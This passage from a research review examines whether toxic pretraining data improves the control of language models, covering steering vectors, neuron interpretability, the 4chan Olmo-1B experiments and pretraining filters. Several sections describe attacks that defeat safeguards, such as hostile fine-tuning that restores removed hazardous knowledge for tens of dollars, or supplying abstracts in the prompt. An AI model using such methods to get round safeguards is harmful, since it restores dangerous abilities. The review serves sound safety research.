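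Vectors from three datasets in Tülu's training mixture scored between 0.92 and 0.99, while those from four outside datasets scored between 0.73 and 0.98. The researchers then repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of the seven. Vectors from Tülu's training data again scored higher on average, by about 0.09, compared with 0.07 on Tülu itself.

Tülu's developers had trained it on only part of one dataset, which allowed a closer comparison. The examples they used gave a score of 0.924, and those they left out gave 0.928. The quality of the examples therefore seems to matter more than whether the model has trained on them. The experiment doesn't test the effect of exposure in pretraining, because both models come from the same base model. But it weakens the idea that a developer must train a model on particular harmful examples to steer with them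 later.

### Many directions for the same behaviour

Entanglement is also hard to interpret because, as Venkatesh and Kurapath showed, several different steering vectors can work equally well for one behaviour. Suppose activations have three dimensions and later layers ignore the third. If the direction for toxicity is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for informality is (0.1, 0.995, 0), their cosine similarity is 0.1. Adding 2 to the third coordinate of both vectors raises their cosine similarity to 0.82 without changing their effects on the output.

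Venkatesh and Kurapath also added 50 random perpendicular directions, one at a time, to each steering vector. The average effect was negligible for most traits but reached 0.29 standard deviations for sentiment in the Qwen model, so some perpendicular directions do have an effect. Braun similarly found that seven styles of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that refusal vectors pointing in quite different directions, with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, worked through sets of internal connections that overlapped by about 90 per cent.

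A developer can still steer with any of the equivalent vectors, so their existence weakens the evidence about entanglement more than it limits control. A finding that one model is less entangled than another is more convincing if the researcher extracted the directions from both in the same way, and more convincing still if steering the less entangled model also has measurably fewer side effects.

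### Are concepts as mixed as superposition suggests?

The argument for exposure also depends on the assumption that networks combine unrelated concepts when they lack the capacity to represent them separately. Much of the early evidence came from neurons, the hidden units in the blocks between a transformer's attention layers, each of which computes one number. The AI company Anthropic (2023) considered neurons unsuitable units for understanding a network, because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. It gave the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

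In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original examples. He treats each neuron as two halves, its positive activations and its negative ones. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job.

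Cammarata also trained versions of a vision model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. If language models represent abuse in the same way, a model that has seen little of it might have a single broad concept of heated or informal speech. More examples could then divide this concept into finer ones, so that steering away from abuse would no longer suppress slang. Exposure would still improve control, but for a different reason from the one Li and colleagues give. However, the vision experiments varied the size of the model, which may not have the same effect as adding data.

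Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using features extracted with a separately trained network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

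If neurons are this orderly, developers may be able to find a harmful behaviour without training a probe. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

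How orderly the neurons are also depends on the measure. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any one token. A pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that their sparsity figures come from one model. In that model, keeping the strongest 7.8 per cent of the neurons for each token raised the prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with the same limit on the error. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 per cent, but that smaller share was about 20 times as many neurons. A behaviour in a large model may therefore involve many neurons, even if each is easy to describe.

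Even if neurons correspond neatly to concepts, the vectors they add to the residual stream must overlap to some extent, because a language model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. But the neuron studies do cast doubt on the idea that a rare concept ends up sharing its direction with unrelated ones. A researcher could test this for toxicity by training models on different amounts of toxic text and listing the concepts whose directions lie closest to toxicity's in each model. In the models trained on filtered data, those concepts should have little to do with abuse if low exposure mixes concepts arbitrarily, but should be closely related ones, such as anger and slang, if it only makes the model's representation of toxicity coarser.

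## Pretraining runs that add toxic text

Li and colleagues tested whether toxic text makes a model easier to control by training 12 small models that were similar except for the amount of toxic text in their data, then trying to detoxify each one. The models trained partly on posts from the forum 4chan were more toxic at first than those trained only on clean text, but less toxic than them after steering or preference training. This is the most direct experimental support for adding toxic text, though the size of the benefit depends heavily on the test and on what the comparison holds constant.

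### The models

Li and colleagues used Olmo-1B, an open design with about a billion parameters. Their clean text came from C4, a collection of web pages filtered to remove low-quality and offensive material. Every model trained on the same amount of C4, plus enough 4chan text to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 per cent of the total, which therefore grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of C4 was constant, a model trained on more 4chan text could not do worse merely from having seen less clean text. The researchers trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

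The added text made little difference to general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard tests was 51 or 52 per cent at every dose. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models with equal numbers of training tokens scored 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text, 32.8 per cent at a dose of 20 per cent and 31.4 per cent at 25 per cent. These scores are not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and a difference of a point or so means little.

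The models got better at recognising toxicity as the amount of toxic training text rose. The researchers tested this with ToxiGen, a collection of benign and toxic statements in which the toxic ones target 13 demographic groups, such as ethnic minorities and people with disabilities. They showed each model four worked examples and asked it whether a new statement was toxic.

### What the probes found

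Li and colleagues describe Olmo-1B as having 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, or 384 in all. They ran 8,960 ToxiGen statements through a model and recorded every head's activations at the last token. They then fitted one probe per head on four-fifths of the statements, using human ratings as labels, and tested it on the rest.

The study compared a model trained without 4chan text to one trained with 25 per cent 4chan text. The second model's probes were more accurate on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (p = 0.0002). This average gain is small, but the second model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, and those are the heads that matter for steering.

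The paper doesn't state what the statistical test used as its sample. If the sample was the heads, a low p-value means that these two models differ, but two models trained on identical data with different seeds might differ too. A stronger test would compare several models at each dose.

The probes also aren't enough to establish the paper's conclusion that toxicity became less entangled in Olmo-1B. A probe can accurately separate toxic from harmless text even if its direction overlaps with the one for slang. Li and colleagues calculated entanglement only for the toy network trained on Markov chains.

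Accurate probes are still a good sign that steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how accessible about two dozen concepts were to linear methods in five models. The correlation between this measure and the largest effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91. But like Braun's study, it compared concepts within finished models and didn't vary the training data.

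Li and colleagues also fitted probes to the residual stream on a different set of comments and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about six toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan data. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay". Both directions may therefore partly represent the targets of abuse. Steering away from such a direction could make a model avoid mentioning a group at all, rather than mention it respectfully.

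### Inference-time intervention, step by step

The steering method comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, who developed it to make models more truthful. It raised the truthfulness of a model called Alpaca from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent on a test of common misconceptions. For toxicity the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and record the output of every attention head.
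2. Fit a probe to each head and rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on texts held back from the fitting.
3. Select the best heads and leave the others alone. For Olmo-1B, the researchers selected 30 of the 384.
4. For each selected head, find a direction θ of length one that points from toxic towards harmless. This can be the direction the probe has learned, or the line between the average outputs for the two kinds of text. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.
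5. Each time the model generates a token, replace the head's output x with x + ασθ.

The operator sets the strength α by trial and error. Li and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong. Even the weak setting is a large shift. If a head's outputs follow a bell curve, nearly all of them lie within three standard deviations of the average, so moving a typical output by four standard deviations puts it outside the head's usual range on ordinary text.

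σ comes from each model's own activations, so the same α can steer different models by different amounts. If training on 4chan moved toxic and harmless outputs further apart, σ would be larger and "weak" steering would push harder. This is another reason to match the models on the damage steering does rather than on its nominal strength.

### Steering and prompting

The researchers had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences designed to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. An automatic scorer, the Perspective API, rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers measured damage by the model's average prediction error, or loss, on ordinary web text. A loss of 2.60 means the model gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 7.4 per cent, and a loss of 3.23 means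 about 4 per cent.

| Model and treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompted | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompted | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
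| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 10 per cent 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. With weak steering, it scored 16.3 on ToxiGen against the clean model's 36.3, and the two had almost the same loss.

The 4chan model was also less toxic on ToxiGen when the models were compared at higher losses. With weak steering it scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model with medium steering scored 28.3 at a loss of 2.72. With medium steering the 4chan model scored 8.2 at 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering scored 19.8 at 2.88.

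The gain from toxic training data is large on the other test but small or absent on Real Toxicity Prompts. In the same two comparisons, the clean model scores 20.4 and 13.3, and the 4chan model scores 20.1 and 14.3. The losses don't match exactly, but linear interpolation between the tested settings gives an estimate of the clean model's score at other losses. At a loss of 2.65 it would score about 24, 4 points worse than the 4chan model. At 2.85 it would score 14.7, almost the same as the 4chan model.

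Part of the explanation may be that the paper's head probes were fitted on ToxiGen, which was also one of the two tests. Both models had this advantage, but it may have helped the 4chan model more, because ToxiGen's attacks on demographic groups resemble much of what people post on 4chan. A direction fitted to such attacks might also work less well against other kinds of abuse. Fitting the probes on one dataset and testing on several others would show whether that is so.

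Steering changed the 4chan model's score much more than the clean model's on both tests. On Real Toxicity Prompts, weak steering lowered the 4chan model's score by 26 points and the clean model's by 6, so by this measure the 4chan model is clearly more steerable. But 15 of those 26 points only undid the toxicity that the 4chan text had introduced, and a developer cares about how toxic the final output is.

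Steering also damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model at the higher strengths. Medium steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.23, against 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61, against 0.28. If exposure had only given toxicity a cleaner direction, the same intervention should have had fewer side effects. A larger σ could explain the difference, since each nominal strength would then be a larger intervention. Exposure to abuse also lengthens the steering vector in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The ToxiGen results suggest some real improvement in the trade-off beyond this effect, but the steering results don't isolate it.

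The researchers tested prompting, which needs no probes, by putting an instruction to be respectful and unbiased in front of each text. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the instruction barely changed the clean model's score (31.2 to 31.0) but cut the 4chan model's from 46.1 to 24.8, with no measurable increase in loss. This fits the idea that a model with little experience of abuse has trouble following an instruction to avoid it. Even so, the clean model reached the same 24.8 with weak steering, at a loss only 0.01 higher.

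### Fine-tuning and preference optimisation

Li and colleagues also post-trained the models in two common ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The table gives toxicity scores after each.

| Share of 4chan | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, Real Toxicity Prompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts |
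|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the models pretrained with 4chan text were only about 2 points less toxic than the clean model, and their loss was slightly higher (2.71 with 10 per cent 4chan text, against 2.68 for the clean model). With two seeds per mixture, a difference this small could be partly due to chance.

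The DPO results are better evidence for the exposure argument than the steering results, which get more attention in the paper. After DPO, the model trained on 10 per cent 4chan data scored less than half as high as the clean model on Real Toxicity Prompts, with a loss of 2.73 against the clean model's 2.71. Getting the clean model down to a similar score by steering meant a loss of 2.88. DPO also changes the weights, so nobody has to apply steering each time the model runs, and it doesn't rely on probes fitted to one of the tests.

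Oddly, though, DPO barely lowered the clean model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts, from 31.2 to 29.7, while the 10 per cent model's score fell from 46.1 to 13.0. DPO contrasts better and worse answers, so perhaps the clean model represented abuse too poorly to pick up that part of the contrast. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which would be worth checking with preference data written specifically to discourage toxicity.

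Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between the two kinds of post-training in a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, they steered the model towards unwanted traits after each stage of its post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the direction for impoliteness, while the effects of the directions for evil and sycophancy did not weaken until the DPO stage.

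The benefit of adding toxic text also depends on how a developer plans to control the model. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called AxBench, on which steering vectors did poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning. A benefit that appeared only under steering would therefore be of limited use to many developers.

### The rebound above 10 per cent

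With steering, toxicity fell as the share of toxic text rose to 10 per cent and then increased again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After fine-tuning and DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10 or 15 per cent. With strong steering, the 10 per cent model also resisted adversarial prompts somewhat better than the clean one, although attacks on both still often succeeded.

The proposed mechanism alone does not easily explain the rebound. If control depended only on how easily probes can detect toxicity inside the model, the model with 25 per cent 4chan, which had the better probe results, should have been at least as easy to detoxify as the 10 per cent model. Two effects probably compete. More toxic text may keep improving the representation of toxicity while also making the model more prone to write toxic text, and beyond some dose the second effect outweighs the first. Probe results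 for the intermediate doses would help to separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues published them only for the lowest and highest doses.

They also chose the 10 per cent model for their main comparison because it had the lowest toxicity under steering. Picking the best of several doses and reporting its score on the same test tends to make it look slightly better than it is. This can't account for the 20-point gap on ToxiGen, but it might explain some of the 4-point gap on Real Toxicity Prompts.

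### Could something other than toxicity explain the gain?

The models with more 4chan text also trained for longer. At a dose of 10 per cent, the extra text adds about 2.2 billion tokens, or 11 per cent more training. This matters if steerability grows with training, and some evidence suggests that it does. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes steering saved versions of the CrystalCoder model towards anger. The steering had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training and then rapidly became effective, although the model could already express anger when prompted.

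Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering towards evil worked much earlier in OLMo-3, reaching its full effect by about 12 billion tokens. All of the Olmo-1B models trained for longer than that, but smaller models may need more text. Training for 11 per cent longer seems unlikely to explain the large gains on ToxiGen or after DPO, but it could explain part of the smaller ones. Li and colleagues could have answered this question by steering the versions with equal numbers of tokens that they had saved and used for the MMLU comparison.

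A more serious doubt is whether the 4chan text is almost completely toxic, as Li and colleagues describe it. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) collected the posts from a single board, "Politically Incorrect", between 2016 and 2019, and described the dataset in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. They scored the posts with the same Perspective API that was later used to evaluate the Olmo models, and only 37 per cent scored above 0.5 on its 0-to-1 scale. If toxic posts are about as long as the others, adding 10 per cent 4chan text adds roughly 4 per cent toxic text. The rest of the 4chan text is political argument, jokes, slang and people replying to one another.

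C4 probably contains much less of this kind of conversation, so the extra training may have taught the models about informal speech as well as toxicity. That alone could improve control, because a model that has seen plenty of harmless slang may be more likely to represent slang and hostility separately. Using a board with both harmless and toxic posts also happens to follow King and Zeng's advice to draw cases and controls from one source. The harmless posts might then account for some of the improvement that the paper attributes to the toxic ones.

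Li and colleagues did not train a model on C4 plus harmless posts from a forum similar to 4chan, or one on C4 plus only the toxic 4chan posts. Comparing the two would help show whether the benefit comes from toxicity or from forum text in general. If harmless posts gave most of the benefit, developers could get it without teaching the model to write abuse.

The board also contains a narrow range of abuse. According to Papasavva and colleagues, its discussions feature politics, hate, misogyny and racism, in a distinctive slang. A polite but contemptuous email has little in common with these posts. Training on 4chan might help a model suppress open bigotry but not veiled insults.

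### One scorer, small models

Every toxicity score in the experiment comes from the Perspective API, and Li and colleagues report no human ratings of the output. Automatic scores can improve for the wrong reasons. If strong steering makes a model ramble, its output will probably count as non-toxic. The loss doesn't fully guard against this, because it measures how well the steered model predicts other people's text rather than whether its own text makes sense. Stranisci and colleagues also found that automatic filters over-flag sentences that mention certain groups. If Perspective shares that fault, a model could lower its toxicity score by avoiding mention of the groups that ToxiGen's prompts are about.

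Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the scoring tool, will close the service on 31 December 2026, according to its notice *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who wants to rescore the original outputs with the same tool has until then. Later experiments will need a different scorer, and ideally some human judges, so their results won't be directly comparable with the original ones.

The models are also very small by current standards. Reflection trained Beam on about a thousand times as much text. The lowest dose above zero, 5 per cent, is about a billion tokens of 4chan. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, the same amount would be 0.1 per cent. The experiment can't show whether a billion tokens would be enough at that share, because the number of toxic examples and their share rose together.

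### Later work

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a version with larger models. Cost can't be the main reason, since each of the original runs took under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

The closest later experiment, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used 1.7-billion-parameter models and 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text went along with harmful requests most often. The researchers regard this as complementing the 4chan result. But their other models saw harmful material that had been rewritten with warnings, turned into refusals or marked with a tag, and so learned a safer response along with the content. In the 4chan experiment, the clean base model was less toxic than the one trained with 4chan text. The newer result therefore supports teaching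 models about harm, but it is not evidence for adding raw abuse.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering training data can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. It speculates that adding bad data may help only with propensities such as toxicity, which a model can display without precise knowledge.

Developers may not need to add toxic text to the training data of larger models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could steer OLMo-3 towards evil after only 0.22 per cent of its pretraining, and found a broadly similar pattern in another model, Apertus-8B. They attribute the trait's early appearance to how common it is online. A large model can evidently form a usable direction for bad behaviour from an ordinary pretraining corpus, without a tenth of its training text coming from 4chan. Neither experiment varied the amount of harmful text, though, so more of it might still have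 made steering more precise.

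## Pretraining runs that remove harmful text

Li and colleagues began with clean web pages and added toxic posts. Other researchers have instead removed part of an ordinary corpus and compared the resulting model with one trained on all of it. Their results on toxicity partly agree with the 4chan experiment, but their results on hazardous knowledge mostly count against the idea that a model must know something to avoid it.

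### Filtering toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. They scored every document for toxicity with the Perspective API, which Li and colleagues later used to score their models' output, and dropped documents that scored above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which drops the least toxic documents. They measured how often each model wrote toxic text, and how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The table shows the changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

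| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Recognising toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering made the models less toxic and worse at recognising toxicity, though the first effect was much larger. On the Pile, the strictest filter reduced the models' toxic output by 31.1 per cent and their ability to recognise toxicity by 2.7 per cent.

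Most of the loss in recognition was on difficult examples. On ToxiGen, the strictest filter lowered the C4 model's score only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the last round of adversarial entries from Vidgen and colleagues, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, and about three-quarters of that drop came from lowering the filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. Documents that score between 0.3 and 0.5 are borderline cases, and optimal design theory would predict that such cases are especially informative. But lowering the threshold by the same amount mattered much less on the Pile, so the effect may depend on the corpus.

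The loss probably isn't due to having less training data. A writing-quality filter that kept only 46 per cent of C4 improved recognition by 1.8 per cent, and the inverse toxicity filter, which also removed data, gave the best recognition on every test. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend inverse filters to developers whose models have to work with toxic material.

These experiments confirm the dilemma that Li and colleagues describe, but they don't test the proposed solution. Longpre and colleagues did not try to detoxify their models after pretraining, so they can't say whether the models trained on more toxic text would have ended up less toxic. They also used the same scorer to filter the documents and to judge much of the output, which may make filtering look somewhat more effective than it is.

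### Removing a whole subject

Rathi and Radford provide the strongest evidence that a model can be ignorant and still controllable. They wanted to remove a dangerous subject from a model's training, but the models they could afford were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. They removed medicine instead, while trying to preserve the closely related subject of biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and compared three kinds of filtering. Suppose that a travel article contains one paragraph about the symptoms of malaria:

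- Document filtering either drops the whole article or keeps all of it, depending on how medical the article is overall.
- Loss masking keeps the article, and the model reads the paragraph on malaria, but the training procedure ignores the model's errors in predicting the medical tokens. The model gets no practice at producing them.
- Token removal also ignores those errors, and replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the words.

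Medical language is scattered widely through the corpus, so it matters whether a filter removes whole documents or individual tokens. Only about 23 per cent of the documents had no medical tokens. In the documents that the document filter removed, about half the tokens were not medical. Filtering by token therefore removed more of the model's medical ability for the same loss of ability in biology.

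Rathi and Radford measured the size of the effect by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Reflection uses the same kind of calculation to judge changes to its training data. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

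The figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation. In such training runs, computing power grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model would have used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. But other tests leave little doubt that the filtering worked. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change. After training as chatbots, the token-filtered models answered health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media.

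### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

A chatbot should refuse a medical question rather than give nonsensical advice. If a model must understand a subject to respond to it properly, teaching the filtered models to refuse such questions should have been difficult.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chatbots to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer general requests normally. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both types. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused general requests almost as often as health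 questions.

Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish material it has seen from material it hasn't. After token removal, medical words are almost entirely new to the model, so simply refusing unfamiliar language works. Toxicity is different because abusive text consists largely of ordinary words. A model trained on filtered text has seen those words many times in harmless contexts, so the words alone don't show that a passage is abusive.

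This may also explain why document filtering did so badly, although Rathi and Radford don't make the connection. The filter left medical words in many documents that were mainly about something else, so the model would have seen these words in training without learning much medicine. A model trained on the vocabulary of abuse but little actual abuse would be in a similar position. If this explanation is right, the unfiltered model could refuse because it had learned the subject, and the token-removal model could refuse because the subject was entirely unfamiliar, while the model with partial knowledge had neither advantage. Removing some of a subject could then leave a developer with less control than removing all of it or none.

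Results from probing the models' internal representations also fit the explanation. Probes could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as accurately in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But when Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell neurology papers from papers on infectious disease, the probes were much less accurate in models trained with token filtering. The representations in those models still separated medicine from other subjects, but were much worse at separating topics within medicine. Document filtering caused no such loss. This test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters.

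A rule of refusing unfamiliar requests could fail in ways that the refusal experiment did not test. A model might wrongly refuse a harmless question about a recent invention. The experiment's general requests probably included few harmless subjects that were new to the model, because they came from a standard set of everyday instructions. A model might also answer a dangerous question that a user had rephrased in everyday words. The rule would then have failed to prevent an answer, although the answer would probably be useless if the model knew nothing about the subject.

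### How well filtering survives an attack

Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it on the missing material. *Deep Ignorance* tested this attack on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers wanted to exclude knowledge that might help someone develop a biological weapon, so they used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining corpus. A weaker version used a classifier late in training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The whole procedure took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model.

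The filtered models kept their general abilities but scored near chance on questions about the removed subject when they had to judge complete answers without seeing a list of options. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

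That durability may apply only to knowledge. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced unsafe images after training on data from which a filter had removed every image it flagged, and fine-tuning on only safe images made them produce more of them. Image generators work differently from language models, so this is only indirect evidence about text. But *Deep Ignorance* also reports attacks on language models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful text in general, and these models showed no consistent gain in resistance.

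Filtering gave no protection when a user supplied the missing knowledge. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions meant to be hard for non-experts to answer unaided but easy with the right scientific abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. This is a serious weakness for models that can search the web, because they can find the missing information there.

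This gap was closed by circuit breaking, a form of post-training that teaches a model to scramble its activations when they represent a forbidden subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract, and across the attacks overall the combination worked better than either safeguard alone. This counts against the view that filtering leaves developers with nothing to control. The filtered models evidently represented the subject well enough for circuit breaking to act on it, even though they had learned few of its details. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

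An attacker's costs depend mainly on the data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one of the *Deep Ignorance* attacks would cost about 50 dollars. Collecting suitable text could be far more expensive. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the hazardous-knowledge documents and test questions it drew on cost over 200,000 dollars to create, and genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

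Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the attacker already has the removed data. They removed viral proteins from the training set of models that predict missing parts of proteins, much as language models predict words. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this made predictions about viral proteins worse and had little effect on predictions about other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for at most about 80 dollars.

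The filter's effects were also uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77 per cent of the large model's loss in predicting viral proteins. On a separate test of predicting how mutations affect proteins, performance on the influenza family barely changed. A developer can therefore remove everything about a subject and still leave the model competent in parts of it, presumably because the model can generalise from related material.

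Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a more modest effect from an experiment at Anthropic. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tested the model on four-option questions. Its accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing would give 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance:

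(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The model did not score significantly worse on tests of harmless abilities. But it had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would bring that knowledge back.

The classifier that best identified harmful documents in a test on artificial examples did not help as a second check in the pretraining filter. The model trained with this two-step filter scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter, probably because real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples. A filter's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered data and testing it on such questions.

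### Training against the removed text

Documents that a filter removes can still be useful in pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed the most medical 20 per cent of the corpus and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one reversed step on the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the next token less likely instead of more likely.

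They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need for fine-tuning before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. For models with about a billion parameters, the averages were as follows:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 150,000 |
| Token removal | 230,000 |
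| Document filtering with reversed steps | 2,090,000 |

With the reversed steps, the attack took about 20 times as long as with filtering alone, compared with three times as long in the smallest models. The steps did little harm to general abilities and somewhat more to ability in biology. The developer deliberately trains on undesirable text, as Li and colleagues recommend, but the model never practises imitating it. Glarou and Jaggi leave open how the reversed steps change the model's internal representations, so it is unclear whether the steps would make it easier or harder to steer the model on medicine.

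Even two million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining, and less than a hundredth of the 300 million that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. The tests differ too much to compare directly, because Glarou and Jaggi's models were smaller and a model may learn to predict the wording of medical papers well before it can answer difficult questions about them. So a claim that filtering is durable means little unless it specifies which ability the attacker is trying to restore.

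### Whom the filters remove

Filters also change how often different groups of people appear in training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven common filters to samples of English web pages and counted the mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up in a public database. Their "post-colonial" group consists of people from formerly colonised countries and of minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that five of the filters removed.

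| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
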